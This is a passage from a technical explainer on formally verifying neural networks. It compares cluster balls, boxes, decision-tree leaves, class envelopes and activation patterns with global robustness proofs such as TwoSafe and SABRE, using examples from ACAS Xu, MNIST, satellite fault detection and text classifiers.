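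Irfan and colleagues obtained an average of 5,067 clusters and 75,801 boxes per network. They left out the five networks for which the table always advises "clear of conflict" and randomly sampled 36,375 boxes from the other 45, about 1% of the total. Marabou finished 36,277 of these in under 20 minutes each and another 95 in under two hours each. It finished the last three within 45 minutes on 96 processor threads.

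This apparently large improvement over the timeouts in the DeepSafe experiment came on an easier task. Each network had about 810,000 training points, so an average box holds around 11 points, compared with 375 for an ACAS Xu cluster. The verifier was also newer and the networks were smaller.

On average, 97.68% of the sampled volume was safe, and the median was 99.66%. The safe share was above 95% for 41 of the 45 networks, above 80% for three more, and 67.03% for the last. Gopinath and colleagues checked only one of the 45 networks, so their results could have been quite different if they had picked another.

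These percentages are shares of the boxes' volume, not of the whole input space. The gaps between boxes include the places where the advice changes and errors are most likely. That may be why the safe share is higher than the 94.4% agreement with the table, which also counts states next to a boundary. Some gaps lie well inside an area with one advisory, and Irfan and colleagues left covering those with boxes to future work.

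Unlike the experts in the DeepSafe study, they also checked whether wrong advice could cause a collision. They computed every position the two aircraft could reach if the drone kept following the networks' advice. A first attempt, with 6.86 million cells, was inconclusive. With 34.6 million smaller cells, the analysis showed that the aircraft could never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they lost vertical separation.

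This proof assumes one intruder, constant speeds and exact turn rates. Under these assumptions, it supports the view that an isolated wrong advisory can be harmless, because the drone receives new advice at every step. It doesn't show that the ACAS Xu network's particular errors are harmless.

### Predicting how a driver will react

The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* summarises a project on returning control of a partly automated car to its driver. Drivers find it hard to stay attentive when the car is driving itself, so the researchers trained a network to predict how a driver would take over, including how quickly. They also designed a controller that uses sounds, lights or vibration to alert an inattentive driver.

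In their guidance from the project, Grese and Pasareanu describe a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. They suggest proving that it never labels a fast reaction as slow. Labeling a slow reaction as fast seems more dangerous, since the car might then hand control to a driver who isn't ready. The same kind of query can rule out that mistake too.

Instead of checking a fixed radius as DeepSafe does, Grese and Pasareanu search for the verified radius around each centroid. Since a verifier gives a verdict on only one radius at a time, this takes a series of queries. One method is to keep halving the range of possible answers. For the first star cluster in the small network, where the ball is safe at any radius below 0.75, a search between 0 and 1 might run as follows:

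1. The ball of radius 0.5 is safe.
2. The ball of radius 0.75 contains a tie, which counts as a violation.
3. The ball of radius 0.625 is safe.
4. The ball of radius 0.6875 is safe, and the search could stop there or continue for more precision.

DeepSafe's single check at r = 0.8 would only report that the cluster is unsafe. The search yields a usable safe region.

The search can also end with a verified radius of zero, so it proves nothing beyond the centroid. This can happen when the network mislabels the centroid, when the centroid lies almost on a boundary, or when the verifier times out at every radius it tries. Mislabelling is a particular risk when a cluster consists of separate groups and its centroid falls between them. Better initial centres for k-means might then help separate the groups. Grese and Pasareanu give no radii for the driver network, so it is unclear how often the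 search fails this way.

Grese and Pasareanu also suggest using the counterexamples to generate similar inputs and retrain the network, but they give no figures for how much this improves robustness. Pasareanu says retraining is difficult and expensive, can produce a network quite different from the original, and may be impossible without more data. An alternative, NNrepair, uses a constraint solver to find small changes to a few weights. In one small example, changing a single weight from −1.5 to −1.9 corrects a misclassified input without changing the network's other answers.

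Either way, the earlier proofs no longer apply once the weights change, so the verifier has to check every cluster again.

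## Are there better ways to draw the regions?

A ball around a centroid is only one way to turn a group of labelled points into a region, and using a different shape can change the verifier's result. In the clustering example, the fifteen points form three squares of side 1, with stars on the left, circles in the middle and stars on the right. The small two-neuron network outputs "circle" when x₁ is between 1.25 and 9.3, and "star" otherwise.

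The table compares balls with four other shapes. A box is the smallest axis-aligned rectangle that contains a cluster. A decision tree divides the input space by testing one input variable at a time, and the final parts are its leaves. A class envelope is one box around all the points with the same label. A neural activation pattern lists neurons that must be active or inactive, and its region contains every input that meets those conditions. Each cell gives the range of x₁ in the region and the verifier's result.

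| Shape | Left-hand stars | Circles | Right-hand stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (r = 0.8) | −0.3 to 1.3: counterexample | 3.7 to 5.3: safe | 9.7 to 11.3: safe |
| Box | 0 to 1: safe | 4 to 5: safe | 10 to 11: safe |
| Tree leaf | up to 2.5: counterexample | 2.5 to 7.5: safe | above 7.5: counterexample |
| Class envelope | 0 to 11, for all stars: counterexample | 4 to 5: safe | same region as the left-hand stars |
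| Activation pattern | up to 1: safe | 1 to 7: counterexample | above 7: counterexample |

The stars' envelope fails because it contains the circles. All the other counterexamples lie in the gaps between the groups, where there are no labeled data points. The network may be wrong there, or the region may have the wrong label.

Balls, boxes, leaves and envelopes can all come from the data alone, whereas an activation pattern depends on the network under test.

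### Boxes instead of balls

Boxes avoid several problems with balls. The box around the left-hand stars contains all five of them and nothing beyond their range, unlike the ball around the same stars.

A box can also be narrow in one direction and long in another. In an earlier example, the ball around three stars at (0, 5), (0, 0) and (0, −5) also contained two circles at x = 2.5. The box around the same stars is a vertical line segment, which contains neither circle. But it has no width, so a proof over it doesn't cover a star at x = 0.01. Widening the box would help, though someone would have to choose the width.

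Boxes are also easy to verify, because every verifier accepts a lower and upper limit for each input. They would have avoided DeepSafe's mismatch between L2 clusters and L1 checks.

They still need the label-consistency assumption, because a box around two separate groups of stars also contains the gap between them.

### Grids, clusters and trees

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, generate boxes automatically for networks that help to run computer systems, for example by predicting the speed of a mobile connection. Experts usually write specifications for such networks by hand. Jin and colleagues compare three ways of dividing up the data:

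- The grid method cuts the range of every input into ten equal parts and keeps the cells that contain data.
- The clustering method runs ordinary k-means and draws the smallest box around each cluster.
- The tree method, which is AutoSpec itself, trains a decision tree and turns each leaf into a box.

Each box then gets the most common label among the points inside it. If the output is a number instead of a label, the box gets the interval within one standard deviation of the mean.

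Each question in the tree is chosen by how well it separates the labels. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. The fifteen points are ten stars and five circles, so their impurity is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. Asking whether x₁ is at most 2.5 separates five stars, with an impurity of 0, from five stars and five circles, with an impurity of 0.5. This lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.33. Asking next whether x₁ is at most 7.5 separates the stars from the circles in the mixed group, so all three leaves are pure.

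The tree uses labels to decide where to split, as label-guided k-means does, but it needs no distance, so changing the units of an input doesn't affect the splits. An irrelevant input can still lead to a bad split. In the earlier example, where y is irrelevant, splitting on y separates the sampled stars and circles just as well as splitting on x does. If the tree splits on y, the leaf for stars contains the point (1, 15), which is a circle.

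Leaves also extend far beyond the data. The leaf for the left-hand stars has no left edge, so it includes (−1000, 0). Its right edge is at 2.5 only because that is halfway between the nearest star and the nearest circle. A network that switches to "circle" at 1.25 fails the check, although the data contain no evidence that 2.5 is a better place to switch.

### How well do the boxes predict labels?

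Jin and colleagues test the boxes on data that they did not use to draw them. A test point is correct if it falls in a box with its own label, wrong if it falls in a box with another label, and missed if it falls in no box. If boxes overlap, the point has to match all those that contain it. Precision is the share of correct points among the correct and wrong ones. Recall is the share of correct points among the correct and missed ones. The F1 score combines them:

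F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The grid method ran out of time on the last two datasets, where dividing each input into ten parts would create 10⁷⁸ and 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells.

| Dataset | Inputs | Grid | K-means | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | 96.85 | 90.36 | 99.63 |
| Network throughput | 4 | 87.19 | 82.05 | 83.63 |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | – | 93.71 | 99.98 |
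| Radio beam management | 4,096 | – | 16.65 | 60.36 |

The tree beats k-means on all four datasets, but only narrowly on throughput, where the simple grid is best. Jin and colleagues report that the tree's F1 score is on average 68% higher than the next best method's. Nearly all of this gain comes from beam management, where the tree scores 3.6 times as high as k-means.

Jin and colleagues' version of k-means ignores labels and uses a fixed number of clusters, between 30 and 3,000 depending on the dataset, so the results don't show how well label-guided k-means would work. In their version, a cluster of 60 stars and 40 circles becomes a box labeled "star" with 40 errors, whereas label-guided k-means would split the cluster again. The comparison suggests that labels are useful for drawing regions, which DeepSafe already assumes.

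The scores also favour trees. A tree's leaves fill the whole input space, so almost no test point can be missed and recall is close to 100%. With perfect recall, a precision of only 43.22% is enough to give the tree its F1 score of 60.36 on beam management. More than half of the 45,000 test points in that task fell in a leaf with the wrong label, so checking a network against those labels would often count its correct predictions as errors.

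K-means has the opposite problem on this dataset, because about 76% of the test points fell outside every box. The likely cause is the number of inputs. Jin and colleagues split their data 6:1:3, so the 3,000 clusters held about 30 points each. A new point from the same distribution as those 30 has a 2/31 chance, or 6.5%, of being higher or lower than all of them on any one input. To fall inside the box, it has to stay within their range on all 4,096 inputs, which is very unlikely unless the inputs vary together.

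For throughput, boxes drawn from data did much better than rules written by people. These rules covered steady trends, such as four rising values followed by a higher fifth. They had a precision of 89.62% but missed most of the data, so their F1 score was 54.22. Jin and colleagues also checked a small throughput network against AutoSpec's boxes and found a case where throughput had been rising but the network predicted a sharp fall.

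### What AutoSpec's guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each box. They define a box's accuracy as the share of all inputs that are not errors, where an error is an input inside the box with a different label from the box's. To estimate it, they count the errors among N data points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, then gives

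true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about 0.55 percentage points.

The score can be misleading because it counts points outside the box as correct. Suppose a box contains 0.1% of the data, or 50 points, and none of them has the box's label. Its measured accuracy is still 99.9%, and the formula certifies at least 99.35%. Choosing the most common label in the box prevents this on the data used to draw it, but such a failure on new data would barely lower the score.

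Jin and colleagues count how many boxes still meet their guarantee on the test data. On beam management, all of the tree's boxes do, even though most of the test points inside them have the wrong label. This is possible because a box that holds only a few points in ten thousand can meet its guarantee even if all of those points have the wrong label.

A more useful measure would divide the errors by the number of points inside the box. If 50 points fall inside and all have the right label, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an accuracy of about 83%. This is much lower than 99.35%, but it describes the inputs inside the box.

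The formula also assumes that someone fixed the box before seeing the data, but Jin and colleagues apply it to the same data that produced the boxes. A method that drew a tiny box around every data point would make no errors on those points, even if the boxes predicted the labels of new points badly.

The held-out test suggested earlier for DeepSafe's balls would solve both problems, with errors counted inside each box. If the guarantee should hold for all boxes at once, one can divide δ by the number of boxes. With 1,000 boxes, 50 correct points in a box would then guarantee about 69% instead of 83%.

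### One region for a whole class

A class envelope is the most ambitious shape because one proof could cover nearly all the examples in a class. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) proved three such regions safe for a system that detects faults in satellites.

The faults occur in reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. The system measures changes in a wheel's friction and summarises them in a histogram. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons then classifies the histogram as "no C", C1, C2 or C3, based on whether it shows a fault called anomaly C and how urgent the fault is.

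Longuet and colleagues collected the correctly classified histograms of each class and let each bar range from 0 to its highest value in the class. These ranges formed an envelope for each class, but the envelopes overlapped too much for any of them to be safe, as with the stars' envelope in the opening example.

They therefore added a limit on the weighted sum of the bars, in which each bar's height is multiplied by its position. A histogram with 0.4 in the first bar and 0.4 in the third has a weighted sum of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6. Moving the second 0.4 to the sixth bar raises the sum to 2.8. They required the sum to be between 1.32 and 1.83 for C1, and between 2.56 and 4.29 for C3. These constraints are linear, so Marabou accepts them. The "no C" class also needed limits on the average height of three and four neighbouring bars.

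With these additions, Marabou proved the regions for "no C", C1 and C3 safe. These regions exclude few of the histograms they came from (1.3% for "no C", 11% for C1 and none for C3). Longuet and colleagues found no constraints that made the proof succeed for C2 or for any class of a second fault, anomaly D. C2 lies between C1 and C3 in urgency, so its histograms probably resemble those of both.

A proof about one region that covers 89% of a class's examples is a much stronger result than a proof about one cluster among thousands, but the problem was also much easier because the network has only ten ReLUs. The proof doesn't cover the software that computes the histogram from the raw measurements.

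The regions also depend partly on the network, because Longuet and colleagues left out histograms it misclassified and chose constraints that would let the proofs succeed. If the network had wrongly rejected an unusual kind of C1 histogram, that kind would be missing from the C1 envelope.

### Regions of sentences

For text, a region may contain almost no real inputs. A text classifier first converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which ideally places sentences with similar meanings close together. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around one embedded sentence may contain no other valid sentence. A proof about such a ball would be correct but nearly useless, because it would cover only one real sentence.

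Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. One of their test cases is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. They use two measures to compare regions. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier proves safe. Generalisability is the share of new sentences with similar meanings whose embeddings fall inside the regions. Smaller balls raise verifiability but lower generalisability.

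Casadio and colleagues build regions from variations of real sentences. Starting from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they delete or repeat words, introduce typing errors, or ask a language model to rephrase the question. They then embed all the versions and draw the smallest box that contains them. These boxes were easier to verify and more likely to contain new sentences than L-infinity balls around single sentences. They attribute this partly to better size and partly to better shape.

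Casadio and colleagues also draw boxes around whole classes and around k-means clusters. If a box contains a sentence from another class, they move one side inwards until that sentence is just outside, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences. For example, suppose a circle lies at (0.9, 0.5) in the box around the left-hand stars. Moving the right side to just below 0.9 loses two stars, while moving the top or bottom past the circle would lose three, so they move the right side. The remaining box still reaches almost to the circle, so a network that correctly outputs "circle" in a small area around (0.9, 0.5) would fail the check. They acknowledge that such boxes may be impossible to verify.

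A box fits poorly when the data lie along a diagonal. Points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) need a box of area 4, most of it far from any point. The smallest convex shape containing the points, their convex hull, is just the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). But the time to compute a convex hull grows roughly as pᵐᐟ² for p points in m dimensions. For 100 points in 30 dimensions, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

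Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the data so that the directions in which the data varies most line up with the axes. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the box around the three diagonal points is also just a line. The rotation needs little computation, and DeepSafe could use it for clusters too.

Rotation can't help when the embedding is wrong. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this sentence falls in the verified region, the network provably gives it the wrong label. The region is then wrongly certified, and the error is hard to notice because nobody can convert an arbitrary point in the region back into a sentence.

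Generalisability would also be a useful measure for clusters of images or aircraft data. Measuring it requires only new examples of each class and a count of how many fall inside the regions.

### Regions defined by neurons

On MNIST, that count is zero for the usual balls around single images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances between all pairs of images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs were much farther apart in L-infinity distance than 0.05, the largest perturbation in the 2021 verification competition. Larger balls soon include adversarial examples. One training image of a 1 had an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, closer than the most similar test image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found that balls of radius 0.2 contained no MNIST test images.

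Their alternative relies on the network's own neurons. Two images of a 1 may differ in many pixels and still activate mostly the same neurons. To find the pattern for a label, Geng and colleagues run the network on every training image with that label and count how often each neuron is active. A threshold δ, such as 0.99, then determines the pattern:

- A neuron that is active for at least 99% of the images must be active.
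- A neuron that is active for at most 1% of the images must be inactive.
- Any other neuron is free.

In the two-neuron network, ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − 7) are both inactive for all the left-hand stars, and the region for this pattern is the half-plane x₁ ≤ 1. Both neurons are active for the right-hand stars, so a pattern for all ten stars would leave both neurons free, and its region would be the whole plane. Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class, but a class made up of separate clusters may need one for each cluster, as in the opening table.

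The verifier's query is the same as for a cluster, except that the pattern replaces the ball:

for every x that follows the pattern for ℓ, and every wrong label ℓ′: score(x, ℓ) > score(x, ℓ′).

The pattern makes this query easier to answer because the verifier doesn't have to split cases for the neurons that the pattern fixes. The pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons in one MNIST network.

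For this network, Marabou proved that no input that follows the pattern for 1 can get any other label. The proof has no distance limit, so it covers the entire input space. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow the pattern, and the paper's claim to recall 84% of the data on MNIST comes from this count. At the same threshold, about 78% of all 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their own digit.

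The threshold δ has a large effect. At δ = 1, the pattern for 1 includes 99% of the test images of a 1, but also eight images of other digits, and Marabou could construct inputs that followed the patterns of two digits. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no input follows two patterns, so these regions, unlike the balls of different clusters, can't overlap. But lowering δ also excludes more images of the correct digit, because at 0.99 each of hundreds of neurons may exclude a different 1% of them. At δ = 0.9, only 11% of the test images of a 1 remain.

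### Removing neurons from the pattern

Some neurons in a pattern are unnecessary for the proof. Geng and colleagues (2024) remove them by freeing one neuron at a time and rerunning the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, they leave the neuron free; otherwise, they return it to the pattern.

For the left-hand stars, freeing ReLU(x₁ − 1) would extend the region to x₁ = 7 and include the circles, so this neuron has to stay in the pattern. Freeing ReLU(x₁ − 7) doesn't change the region, because that neuron is always inactive when x₁ is at most 1. The minimal pattern therefore has one neuron.

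For MNIST, the method cut the pattern for the digit 1 from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of test 1s that follow it from 70.11% to 98.59%. The results for 0 and 4 were similar. The method took more than 700 verifier calls per digit. A faster version that frees random groups of neurons needed about 30 calls and reached about 93%.

The starting figure of 70.11% is hard to reconcile with the 84% from 2022, since both are for the digit 1, with the same network design and threshold. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a lower starting point.

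The final figure also needs care because Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if the proof holds either throughout its region or only where the region overlaps a ball around an image. In the second case, many of the test images that follow the pattern could lie outside the ball, where the proof doesn't apply.

They also compared regions on ACAS Xu, for inputs labelled "weak left" in a head-on encounter.

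| Verified region | Share of the weak-left inputs covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns for the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern from all weak-left inputs | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary neurons removed | 32.43% |

A shared activation pattern covers more inputs than separate patterns because it doesn't constrain neurons on which the points differ. Activation patterns do well here because the weak-left inputs form an irregular shape, which balls and boxes fit badly. Even the largest region leaves out two thirds of these inputs.

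### Can a network define its own test?

The main objection to activation patterns is that the regions used to test the network depend partly on the network itself. In an extreme case, one could define the region for 1 as all the inputs that the network labels 1. This region would contain almost all the test images of a 1, but the proof would show nothing about robustness because it would succeed by definition.

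Activation patterns are less circular than this, because they come from the hidden neurons and from images that people labelled. A proof shows that a particular internal state always leads to a particular answer, which isn't true by definition. But removing neurons from the pattern moves it towards the extreme case, because the region keeps growing as long as the network still gives the desired label. High coverage of the test images is then partly another measure of the network's accuracy.

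A 2022 experiment shows how a pattern can hide errors. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images from the verification competition, each with a known adversarial example nearby, and checked only the nearby inputs that also followed the pattern for the image's digit. With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved all seven images safe at a distance of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. The network still misclassified the adversarial examples, but the pattern had excluded them from the region.

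The verified radius that Grese and Pasareanu search for has a milder form of this problem, but a suspiciously small radius is a warning. A pattern's region has no expected size, so there is no comparable warning.

Patterns also need the label-consistency assumption. For the left-hand stars, the pattern's region extends infinitely far to the left, where there are no data. On MNIST, 24 test images follow the pattern of the wrong digit at δ = 0.99. Geng and colleagues also show a test image labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1, although their own count for that digit and threshold is zero. They say the image is mislabelled, which may be true, but the proof can't show whether it is.

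Regions drawn from data are the better choice for comparing two networks or deciding whether a new one is good enough. Both networks are tested on the same regions, and a network's errors can't change which inputs those regions cover. Regions drawn from activation patterns change when the network is retrained, so better results could come from an easier test.

Patterns are more useful while a network is running. Checking whether an input follows a verified pattern takes a single run of the network, and a system could refuse to rely on the network's answer for any input that doesn't follow one. At δ = 0.99, such a system would reject about a fifth of ordinary MNIST images.

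Geng and colleagues tried this idea in 2024 on VGG-19, a much larger network that classifies photographs. The patterns covered about 40% of the training images in the classes they studied. For each covered image that the network classified correctly, they generated 100 adversarial examples, and none of these matched the patterns. But VGG-19 is too large for current verifiers, so nothing has been proved about these patterns. The attacks also aimed only to change the label, and an attack that tried to preserve the pattern as well might have succeeded.

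## How does checking clusters compare with other routes to network-wide guarantees?

Regions defined by balls, boxes or activation patterns all leave out some inputs, and a proof about the regions doesn't apply to those inputs. A global property covers every input in a domain, including inputs unlike any in the data, and doesn't require anyone to define or label regions. But it is harder to prove, and without labels the proof can't show that the network's answers are correct.

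### Why a global property needs two runs

Running the network once on a counterexample is enough to show that a cluster is unsafe, as with the point (1.27, 0.5) for the first star ball in the small star-and-circle network.

Refuting global robustness takes two points. The same network outputs "star" at (1.24, 0.5) and "circle" at (1.26, 0.5), which is a violation because the points are only 0.02 apart but have different labels. Computer scientists call global robustness a two-safety property because exposing a violation takes two runs, whereas one run is enough for an ordinary safety property. A verifier therefore has to search over pairs of inputs, which for the five-input aircraft networks means ten numbers instead of five.

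A violating pair also gives less information about what went wrong. If a true class boundary passes between the two points, both labels may be right. If no boundary does, at least one label is wrong, but someone who knows the correct answer has to identify which.

### Adding confidence to the definition

The simplest global property fails at every class boundary. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by taking the network's confidence into account. The confidence conf(x) is the highest score after softmax. For a distance ε and a threshold τ, the asymmetric property is

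for every x and y: ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ F(x) = F(y).

The symmetric property also requires confidence at the second input:

for every x and y: ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ ⇒ F(x) = F(y).

The asymmetric version dates from 2024, and Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric one in June 2026. When two nearby inputs x and y get different labels, the asymmetric property requires low confidence at both, because x and y can swap roles. The symmetric property requires low confidence at one or both. Under either property, the network may change its label at a boundary where its confidence is low, so an image that changes gradually from a 1 into a 7 no longer necessarily causes a violation.

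A classifier with one input x shows that the two properties can hold up to different values of ε. Suppose the score is x for star and 0 for circle, so the label changes at x = 0. Confidence in "star" is eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which exceeds 0.75 when x is above ln 3, or about 1.10. By symmetry, confidence in "circle" exceeds 0.75 when x is below −1.10. The asymmetric property therefore holds for ε up to 1.10, the distance from the confident inputs to the boundary. The symmetric property holds for ε up to 2.20, the distance between the two confident zones. At ε = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one.

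Athavale and colleagues argue that the weaker property is enough when a system ignores uncertain answers. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes the label "cat" with 60% confidence. A system that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person would not act on the "cat" label.

Once someone has proved the asymmetric property for a domain, any input in that domain with confidence above τ is locally robust to distance ε. Unlike any set of verified clusters, this lets a running system use the confidence to confirm immediately that such an input is robust, without calling a verifier and even if it has never seen anything like the input before.

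### A network can be confidently wrong

Neither definition mentions a true label, so the network that outputs "star" for every input satisfies both, for any ε and τ.

A network can even satisfy these properties while misclassifying every point. If a network classifies all fifteen points of the clustering example correctly, swapping its two outputs makes it label every star "circle" and every circle "star". The swap changes neither the confidence at any input nor whether two inputs share a label, so the swapped network satisfies each property if and only if the original does. A cluster check would catch the error immediately, because the swapped network mislabels the centroids of all three clusters.

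Rescaling a network's scores can change its confidence without changing its labels. Dividing both scores in the one-input example by 100 means that confidence passes 0.75 only for inputs beyond 110. If inputs run from −10 to 10, the network is never confident, so both properties apply to no inputs and hold for any ε. Such a guarantee is vacuous, a risk that Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. Cluster verification avoids this problem because it only compares scores with one another.

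Conversely, a network may be correct throughout every verified ball but switch to another class with high confidence just outside one, which violates both global properties. Passing one kind of check is therefore little evidence that a network would pass the other.

### How TwoSafe follows two inputs at once

Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe to prove these properties. Analysing the two runs separately would lose the fact that the inputs are close. For the two-input network from the first section, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the simple bounds of 0 and 3 allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 3.

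Tracking the difference between the two runs directly gives a much tighter bound. If each input can differ by up to 0.1 between the runs, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the two hidden values also differ by at most 0.2 each, and their sum differs by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

TwoSafe keeps an estimate for each run and a third for their difference, and updates all three layer by layer. The estimates are zonotopes, shapes given by a centre and a set of directions in which one can move by a limited amount. For one input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, it starts from

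x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c can each be anything from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves the pair around the domain, while b and c move the two inputs apart. Their difference is 0.05(b − c), which is never more than 0.1. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed that this form includes every permitted pair and no others.

At the output, TwoSafe checks, for each pair of different labels, whether the network could output one in the first run and the other in the second. A label with confidence above the threshold τ must lead every other label by at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)). This lead is 0.85 at a threshold of 0.7 and 4.6 at 0.99, so a higher threshold rules out more cases and usually makes the proof faster. For the asymmetric property, the second run needs no minimum lead.

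The estimated ranges are wider than the true ones, so a violation found with them may not be real. To check, TwoSafe runs the network on a concrete pair of inputs. If the pair doesn't violate the property, TwoSafe splits the problem in two and tries again.

TwoSafe splits the range of a, b or c. Splitting a at 0, for example, gives one problem with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1. The overlap of 0.1 is just wide enough that both inputs of every pair fall in at least one problem. Cutting the domain itself at 0.5 would be unsound, because a pair such as 0.49 and 0.51 would fall in neither half.

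### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per problem. The smallest has seven ReLUs and is easy to verify. The table gives selected results for the other three: one classifies particles at CERN, one gives aircraft advisories, and one recognises what a person is doing from 561 sensor values.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
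|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | safe, 58 s |
| Particles | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | safe, 0.7 s | safe, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | safe, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | safe, 6,742 s | safe, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | safe, 182 s | safe, 146 s |
| Activity | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | safe, 1.4 s | safe, 11 s |
| Activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
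| Activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | safe, 11 s |
| Activity | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | safe, 2.5 s | safe, 7 s |

The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one at the same threshold. The symmetric property is false for the activity network at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, so the asymmetric property must be false there too, although TwoSafe ran out of memory before deciding the asymmetric case.

The method from 2024 gave Marabou two copies of the network, and its largest test had 15 ReLUs. It also approximated softmax, with an error of up to 0.40 for five labels, which produced false counterexamples on the particle network. TwoSafe can handle far more ReLUs, but size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The largest network was among the fastest to verify and needed no splits in the cases TwoSafe proved, while the symmetric ACAS Xu proof at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The activity network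 was trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that had already helped with other verification problems.

The activity result is the closest of these to a network-wide guarantee on a network of useful size. It covers the entire normalised input space, although most of that space probably contains no readings that a person could produce. At ε = 0.01, all 561 input values can change at once by up to 1/200 of their range.

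The ACAS Xu result covers much less. Its "global" domain is a box that Athavale and colleagues chose. After normalisation, the two angles can each vary by 1, but the distance can vary by only 0.08 and the two speeds by 0.05 each. If every input's full range is at least 1, the box is at most 0.02% of the input space. ε is also small, at 0.001. Katz and colleagues checked the local robustness of an ACAS Xu network at distances from 0.01 to 0.1, which are 10 to 100 times as large.

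The ACAS Xu guarantee may also be vacuous. TwoSafe runs the network on the centres of its zonotopes to check whether any reaches the confidence threshold. It found such inputs for the other three networks but not for ACAS Xu. An input that passes 0.7 may still exist, but ACAS Xu's scores are costs rather than probabilities, so the task doesn't require softmax to produce a high value. Proofs were also faster at higher thresholds, as one would expect if few or no inputs qualify.

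Under TwoSafe's definition, the network's answer is the label with the highest score, but the best ACAS Xu advisory is the one with the lowest. The result therefore applies to advisories only if the researchers reversed the scores first.

DeepSafe's 18 safe aircraft clusters also cover a tiny part of the input space, but each proof covers at least the cluster's centroid and establishes which advisory the network gives. For ACAS Xu, the cluster results are therefore more informative than the global ones, even though they are nine years older.

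### Splitting on differences

Comparing scores instead of labels, as Katz and colleagues did in 2017, also avoids the boundary objection. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, calls a network globally robust for an output ℓ if

for every x and y in the domain: ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |score(x, ℓ) − score(y, ℓ)| ≤ δ.

If the property holds for every output, the winning score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ, so a label that leads by more than 2δ can't change. This lead plays the same role as confidence in the asymmetric property.

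The paper's tool, SABRE, starts from an approximate verifier called RaVeN and splits the problem when the approximation is too loose. It splits on which of the two runs has the larger input to a given ReLU, whereas ordinary verifiers split on whether one ReLU is active or inactive.

Suppose the two inputs to a ReLU differ by d, which can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. When d = 0, the outputs are identical, but RaVeN bounds the output difference with two straight lines that allow a difference of up to 0.1 either way at that point. If SABRE treats positive and negative d separately, the output difference lies between 0 and d in each case, and the error at d = 0 disappears.

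RaVeN by itself settled 115 of the 817 problems in the experiments. SABRE settled another 204, compared with 93 and 98 for two versions that split individual ReLUs. More than 60% of the problems remained unsettled.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by individual splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9–12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23–27 |
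| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6–8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28–31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23–24 |

SABRE did worse on CIFAR-10 because of the problems with the smallest ε. At ε = 1/256 it settled 5 problems, against 16 for each of the others, but at 3/256 it settled 8 against their 4. When the two inputs are very close, the difference between the runs is already small, so splitting on it helps little. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing which run has the larger value doesn't fix either ReLU as active or inactive. Some approximation can therefore remain even after every split has been made.

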